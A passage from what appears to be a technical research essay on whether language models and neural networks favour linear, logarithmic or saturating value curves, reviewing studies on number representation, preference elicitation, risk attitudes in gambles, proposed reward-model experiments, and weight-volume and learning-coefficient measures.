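With a logarithmic input, the logarithm is the simplest curve, and making it level off at 1,000 only doubles its complexity. The straight line is 14 times as complex as the logarithm because its slope against ln x has to grow a millionfold over the range. A language model is far more complicated than one layer of ReLU units, but the table shows why the form of the input could determine which curve is simplest.

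Researchers disagree about whether language models compress numbers in this way. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six models prompts that repeated numbers and recorded the hidden state just before the model repeated the last one. They reduced each hidden state to a position on a line and measured the factor β by which the spacing between successive powers of ten grew. β is 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic one. When they chose the line along which the hidden states varied most, β was between 0.54 and 1.33, which is roughly logarithmic or even more compressed.

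Along the line that best predicted the number itself, β was between 1.15 and 14.87. For Mistral-7B, it was 1.05 by the first method and 14.87 by the second, though the second figure is very uncertain. The same hidden state can contain both directions, so a value readout need not be logarithmic even if the main direction is compressed. Fine-tuning could make the readout use the direction in which amounts are more evenly spaced.

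Some of the compression may also come from the length of the text. A number's digit count roughly tracks its logarithm, since 1,000 is ten times 100 but has only one more digit. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues tested random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B, these gave a β of 0.53, almost the same as the 0.54 for numbers.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate the two effects. He measured the distances between hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A logarithmic scale fitted better than a linear one in all 16 of the later layers he examined. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic scale explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14–32% for the linear scale. A number's logarithm accounted for much more of the variation than its digit count did. The pattern was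 just as strong in a version of Llama without instruction tuning, so it probably comes from pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of text.

Cacioli's results also suggest that the model may not use this scale much. He shifted hidden states along the direction that encodes size and measured how much this changed the model's answers to "which is larger". In an early layer of Llama, the shift had 4.1 times the effect of a shift in a random direction, but only 1.2 times the effect in the layer with the clearest logarithmic pattern. A value judgement might therefore depend on an early, less compressed form of the number, or on another encoding.

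*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that a linear readout could recover the base-2 logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B almost perfectly, even when the prompts mixed ordinary and scientific notation. For numbers in the text of scientific papers, however, the readout explained only 51% of the variation. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) instead reports that the dominant encoding in six models is sinusoidal, meaning that a number sets the positions of several waves with different periods, like the hands of a clock. A linear readout of a fixed set of waves is bounded, but it keeps oscillating instead of settling at a ceiling. It could follow a straight line closely over a limited range and depart far from it outside that range.

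### Pretrained weights as the prior

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so a prior centred on those weights models it better than a prior over random initial weights. Suppose each weight receives an independent, normally distributed change with mean 0 and a small standard deviation s. The output at each amount x is then approximately normal, and its mean is the pretrained model's curve m(x). The covariance between the outputs at amounts x and x′ is s² × Θ(x, x′), where Θ is the neural tangent kernel calculated at the pretrained weights.

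The Gaussian process formula for the odds still applies after subtracting the model's current curve, m, from each curve. The most probable curve is then m itself, and other curves are less probable the further they are from m and the harder it is for small weight changes to produce the difference.

For example, suppose the pretrained curve is m(x) = log2(1 + x), which equals 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 3.46 at x = 10, and that random weight changes give u(10) a standard deviation of 2 around 3.46. A straight line gives u(10) = 10, which is 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, while a curve that levels off at x = 1 gives u(10) = 1, which is 1.2 away. The odds at x = 10 are therefore nearly 100 to 1 for the saturating curve. The same comparison for the wide ReLU network with random weights, given the same values at x = 0 and x = 1, gives odds of 3.8 to 1 for the line.

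The odds depend heavily on s. If the standard deviation at x = 10 were 20 instead of 2, the pretrained curve would hardly matter and the odds would be almost even. An experimenter could base s on how far fine-tuning typically moves the weights. Fine-tuning also leaves less randomness to sample, since repeated runs usually start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in data order and any newly added layers.

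### Eliciting choices between amounts

The cheapest measurement is to ask the model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes described in words and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers into a probability. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

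P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

"Utility Engineering" studied how language models trade one good against another. It used outcomes of the form "N units of X" and fitted the curve U(N) = a × ln N + b to each good. The paper reports that this curve often fits very well. Taken at face value, the result favours logarithmic value functions, which have diminishing returns but no ceiling, over both linear and saturating ones.

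A good logarithmic fit doesn't show that a value curve is logarithmic, because a logarithm can also closely fit a saturating curve over a limited range. For example, the curve N/(N + 100) approaches 1 but never reaches it. A logarithm fitted to its values at N = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 has an R² of 0.95, but at N = 10^8 it predicts a value of 2.2, while the true value is just below 1. Comparing the curves requires fitting all three kinds to the same answers and holding back some of the largest amounts to test the predictions.

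Choices between outcomes that are certain also leave the shape of the curve largely undetermined. A model that always prefers more money could have a linear or a logarithmic value function, because both always rise. Mazeika and colleagues note that such preferences determine only the order of the utilities. Taking the exponential of every utility keeps that order and turns a × ln N + b into e^b × N^a, which is a straight line when a = 1.

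The method infers the shape of the value curve from how inconsistently the model chooses. If a model prefers 200 to 100 no more reliably than it prefers 2 to 1, the fitted utilities rise by the same amount for each doubling, like a logarithm. But an agent with linear values would show the same pattern if its typical error in judging an amount were proportional to that amount. If its errors had a standard deviation of 30% of the amount, it would choose the larger amount 93% of the time when one was double the other and 98% of the time when one was triple. A logarithmic agent with constant errors that also chose the larger amount 93% of the time for doubling would choose it 99% of the time for tripling. A model with linear values could therefore appear to have diminishing returns because its sense of number is compressed.

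A preference for one answer position can make a model's value curve appear to level off. If a model always answers "A" when it compares two very large amounts, averaging over both orders gives 50%, which the fit treats as equal utility. Experimenters can detect this by reporting the two orders separately. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies another part of the prompt. One version requires an immediate answer, and another lets the model reason first.

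### What gambles reveal about the curve

Gambles can show the shape of the curve without relying on errors, provided the model ranks them by average value. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models. The most informative later study is *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). Models chose between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times an average amount, such as $5 or $15 for an average of $10. The study varied the guaranteed payment to find where each model switched, and repeated this with averages from $10 to $10 million.

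Each value function predicts a different pattern of discounts, where a discount is the percentage below a gamble's average that the model would accept as a certain payment. A linear function gives no discount. A logarithm gives 13.4% at every amount, because √(0.5 × 1.5) = 0.866. The curve 1 − e^(−x/s), with s at $10 million, gives almost none at $10, about 1% at $1 million and 12% at $10 million. The function min(x, $1 million), which has a sharp ceiling, gives no discount for small gambles and 25% for an average of $1 million. At an average of $10 million, every payment offered is above the ceiling, so the model's choices should be arbitrary.

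The table gives the approximate discounts that Mikaelson and colleagues observed and the value of θ in the economists' formula that would produce each one. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses the same family of curves to measure attitudes to risk. A curve with constant θ has a ceiling if θ is above 1.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Implied θ | Discount at $10 million | Implied θ |
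| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | near 0 | within 4% of zero | near 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0 | 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 0.4 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.7 | 24% | 1.9 |

No single value of θ fits any of the four frontier models. Their choices are closer to linear for small amounts and more sharply curved for large ones. The curve would have a ceiling if θ stayed clearly above 1 at all larger amounts. By this test, Sonnet 5 looks the most like a saturating agent, while θ is near or below 1 for the other three models at $10 million. That is the largest amount tested, so the results don't show whether any model's curve has a ceiling.

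Mikaelson and colleagues point out that someone may turn down a gamble because extra money is worth little to them or because they dislike uncertainty itself. Their design does not separate the two, so they do not claim to have measured value curves. They suggest that the models may be reproducing human caution about high stakes from their training data, or that safety training may have made them more careful as the consequences grow. In either case, an experimenter would learn about the training data rather than about which curves are simple for the network.

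Nearly linear choices have a similar problem. On an explicit gamble, a model could follow the textbook procedure of calculating each option's average payoff and choosing the larger, whatever it values elsewhere. Newer models in the study were more neutral towards risk and less sensitive to wording, which Mikaelson and colleagues attribute to this procedure. Older models used it more often when they saw all the options together or explained their reasoning first.

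For some models, the answers also depended on who the prompt said would receive the payment. In a separate experiment, models chose between a guaranteed payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens of an imaginary currency. Kimi K3 switched to the guaranteed payment at about 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a person. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 9.1 and 8.0. Five of the nine models distinguished between beneficiaries in this way. A curve fitted to the choices made for a person may describe the model's estimate of human preferences rather than its own value function.

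Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation. All twelve were averse to risk. Their analysis assumes a quadratic utility over return and risk and estimates one number for risk aversion, so it cannot distinguish a logarithm from a saturating curve. For models with accessible internals, they also measured the strength of each preference, which the shape of a value curve depends on, from the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Changing an option's position, or adding a clearly worse third option, altered the strength of preference between the original two but usually not their order.

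Other studies question whether a model has a single value curve. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), neither expected utility nor the leading psychological theory of risky choice matched the gambles Gemma-2-9B preferred. By contrast, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and these utilities predicted 94% of new choices on average. But this accuracy only concerns which outcome a model ranks higher, and a model's rankings can be stable even if the distances between outcomes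 are not.

Answering questions about preferences also differs from acting on them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) classes the choices in *Utility Engineering* as stated preferences. It also describes how Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work, with no reliable effect. A stronger test of a value curve would give the model real tasks with different amounts at stake and check whether its effort follows the curve fitted to its answers.

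### Testing a reward model beyond its training range

A reward model avoids some of these problems because it outputs a number directly. It is a language model whose usual output has been replaced with a single score, and developers use the scores to train other models. An experimenter could fine-tune one on sentences saying that a factory has made N paperclips, in many wordings, with N from 1 to 10 and a target score of N. Over that range, the functions N, 100 × ln(1 + N/100) and min(N, 100) agree to within 5%. At N = 1,000 they give 1,000, 240 and 100, so the model's scores for larger amounts would show which curve it had learned.

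Scores that kept rising in proportion to N would be evidence for linear values, and scores that rose by equal steps for each tenfold increase in N would be evidence for a logarithm. Scores that levelled off would be evidence for saturation, but only if they did this well below the limit imposed by normalisation before the output. Most standard reward-model training would not work for this test because it uses comparisons between two responses. A comparison shows only that more is better, so the spacing of the scores depends on the model and the training settings.

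To find the cause of any bend, the experimenter would need controls:

- Train a copy of the network from random weights. If it extrapolates in a straight line and the pretrained model does not, pretraining is responsible.
- Replace "paperclips" with an invented word. A curve that changes probably reflects opinions about the object.
- Write every amount with ten digits, such as 0000000005, so that length no longer indicates size.
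- Replace each digit with another one consistently, for example 3 with 8, which removes most of what the model knows about numbers.

Tokenization could also produce a false ceiling. In Cacioli's experiment, Llama-3 encoded 25 of the 26 numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, while Mistral split all of them. He also found that models represent the same quantity differently depending on the unit, so "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" are not interchangeable. If a reward model's scores flatten when amounts first need a second token, or when "thousand" becomes "million", the cause may be the notation. Repeating the test in several notations would reveal this.

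A second experiment would train separate copies of the model on each curve over the whole range from 1 to 10^6 and compare how far the weights move. Under the normal prior centred on the pretrained weights, a solution at distance D has a density of e^(−D²/2s²) relative to the starting point, so the prior favours the curve that needs less movement. Like weight norm, this measure compares the density at one solution for each curve and leaves out how many solutions there are. Buchanan and Foster found that fine-tuning could give models preset attitudes to risk with high precision, so even a curve that needs more movement may be easy to train deliberately.

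### Estimating the volume of similar weights

Scherlis and Belrose's method, which produced the earlier estimate for Pythia 31M, measures how much prior mass surrounds a particular trained network. It starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction, and searches for the distance r at which the network's predictions differ from the original's by more than a cutoff. It repeats this in k directions. If the region contains the whole straight path from the centre to each of its points, its volume in n dimensions is approximately

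volume ≈ (S/nk) × (r1ⁿ + … + rkⁿ),

where S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. To get a probability instead of a volume, the method replaces each rⁿ/n with an integral of the prior density along that direction.

The estimate is correct on average but nearly always too low in practice. For example, an ellipse that reaches 100 units from its centre along its long axis and 1 unit along its short axis has an area of 100π. Half of all random directions reach the edge within about 1.41 units, and each of these gives an estimate of 2π or less. The average reaches 100π only because of a few directions close to the long axis, which a small sample will probably miss. The problem is much worse in high dimensions. With 31 million weights, increasing the radius r by one part in 100,000 makes rⁿ more than 10^134 times as large.

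Scherlis and Belrose therefore stretch their random directions towards those in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, and adjust the formula to account for the stretching. In the ellipse, stretching by 10 along the long axis and 0.1 along the short one makes the estimate exactly 100π for every direction. For real networks, they estimate how much to stretch from statistics that the Adam training method already collects. This gave much larger estimates than unstretched directions did. A larger estimate is normally better, because an estimate that is right on average has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 1,000 times too big.

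No one knows how close the improved estimates are to the true values, but they are plausible in some respects. The estimated volume shrank as Pythia 31M learned more. An image network deliberately trained to do badly on some images ended up with a smaller estimated volume than a normal one, although its volume had been larger earlier in training.

An experimenter would fine-tune one copy of a model to linear values and another to saturating values, then measure the volume of weight space around each copy in which its answers about amounts stay the same. The prior should be centred on the pretrained weights. A larger volume around the linear copy would favour linear values, but only if the difference exceeded the error in the measurements. The exponent in the Pythia estimate is 360 million, so a 1% error in it is 3.6 million orders of magnitude, whereas the line and the saturating curve in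 the invented language differed by only 12 bits, or 3.6 orders of magnitude.

Fine-tuning only a few thousand added weights and freezing the rest would make the measurement much easier. The experimenter should use the same stretching for both copies, since stretching that suits one copy better would raise that copy's estimate. Both copies must also fit their targets equally well on the same prompts, or the comparison would partly measure differences in how strict their cutoffs are.

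### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many weight settings give the same function, summarises volume with an exponent. Let V(c) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within c of the solution's own loss. As c approaches zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(c) ≈ A × c^λ,

and λ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens. For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is below c when w is within √c of zero, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁶, the range is c^(1/6) and λ = 1/6. At c = 10^−6, that range extends to 0.1 instead of 0.001. For N weights that all affect the loss in the ordinary quadratic way, λ is N/2, and redundant weights lower it.

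Researchers estimate λ by running noisy gradient descent around the solution. If the density of each weight setting is proportional to e^(−β × loss), and the volume of settings with excess loss below c is proportional to c^λ, the average excess loss is λ/β. With β = 1,000 and an average excess loss of 0.05, for example, λ is 50. The run has to be long enough to explore the region without moving to a different solution. Scherlis and Belrose note that this takes many passes through the data, whereas their own method needs only a few samples.

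Supporters of the theory point to its theorem that, with enough data, solutions with the lowest λ dominate the posterior. Critics object that a low λ need not mean a simple function. For example, suppose a model computes u(x) = a³ × x + b × s(x), where s is a very irregular curve, and the loss is the squared distance from the target. At u = s(x), where a = 0 and b = 1, λ is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. At u = x, where a = 1 and b = 0, λ is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the irregular curve has the lower λ. Cubing b instead of a would reverse the order. The theorem holds in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain why neural networks favour simple functions, and the explanation has to come from the parameter-function map.

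This objection is less damaging to a comparison of value curves, where the aim is to find which curve the network's own parameters favour. A related objection that matters more is that the theorem describes the limit of unlimited data, in which the exponent outweighs both the constant A and the prior. With limited data, A can decide the result. Suppose the line in the example has a constant 1,000 times as large as the irregular curve's. The line then has 100 times as much volume at c = 10^−3, and it falls behind only when c is below 10^−9, a tolerance that fine-tuning may never reach.

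λ might also fail to distinguish the curves. Scherlis and Belrose measured volumes that shrank as if λ were N/2, its maximum, although studies of the coefficient normally find lower values. They suspect this is because they compared predictions rather than training loss, or because their normal prior limits how far the redundant directions extend. If λ were N/2 for both the linear and saturating copies, their volumes would differ only through A, and only a volume estimate could measure that difference.

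Neither number would predict what fine-tuning does. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior, though they find it reasonable that it ends up in one region or another roughly according to their size. They suggest measuring the volume of starting weights from which training arrives at a given behaviour, which would include the effects of the training method. For a language model, the experimenter would fine-tune from small variations on the pretrained weights and count how many lead to a curve that levels off.
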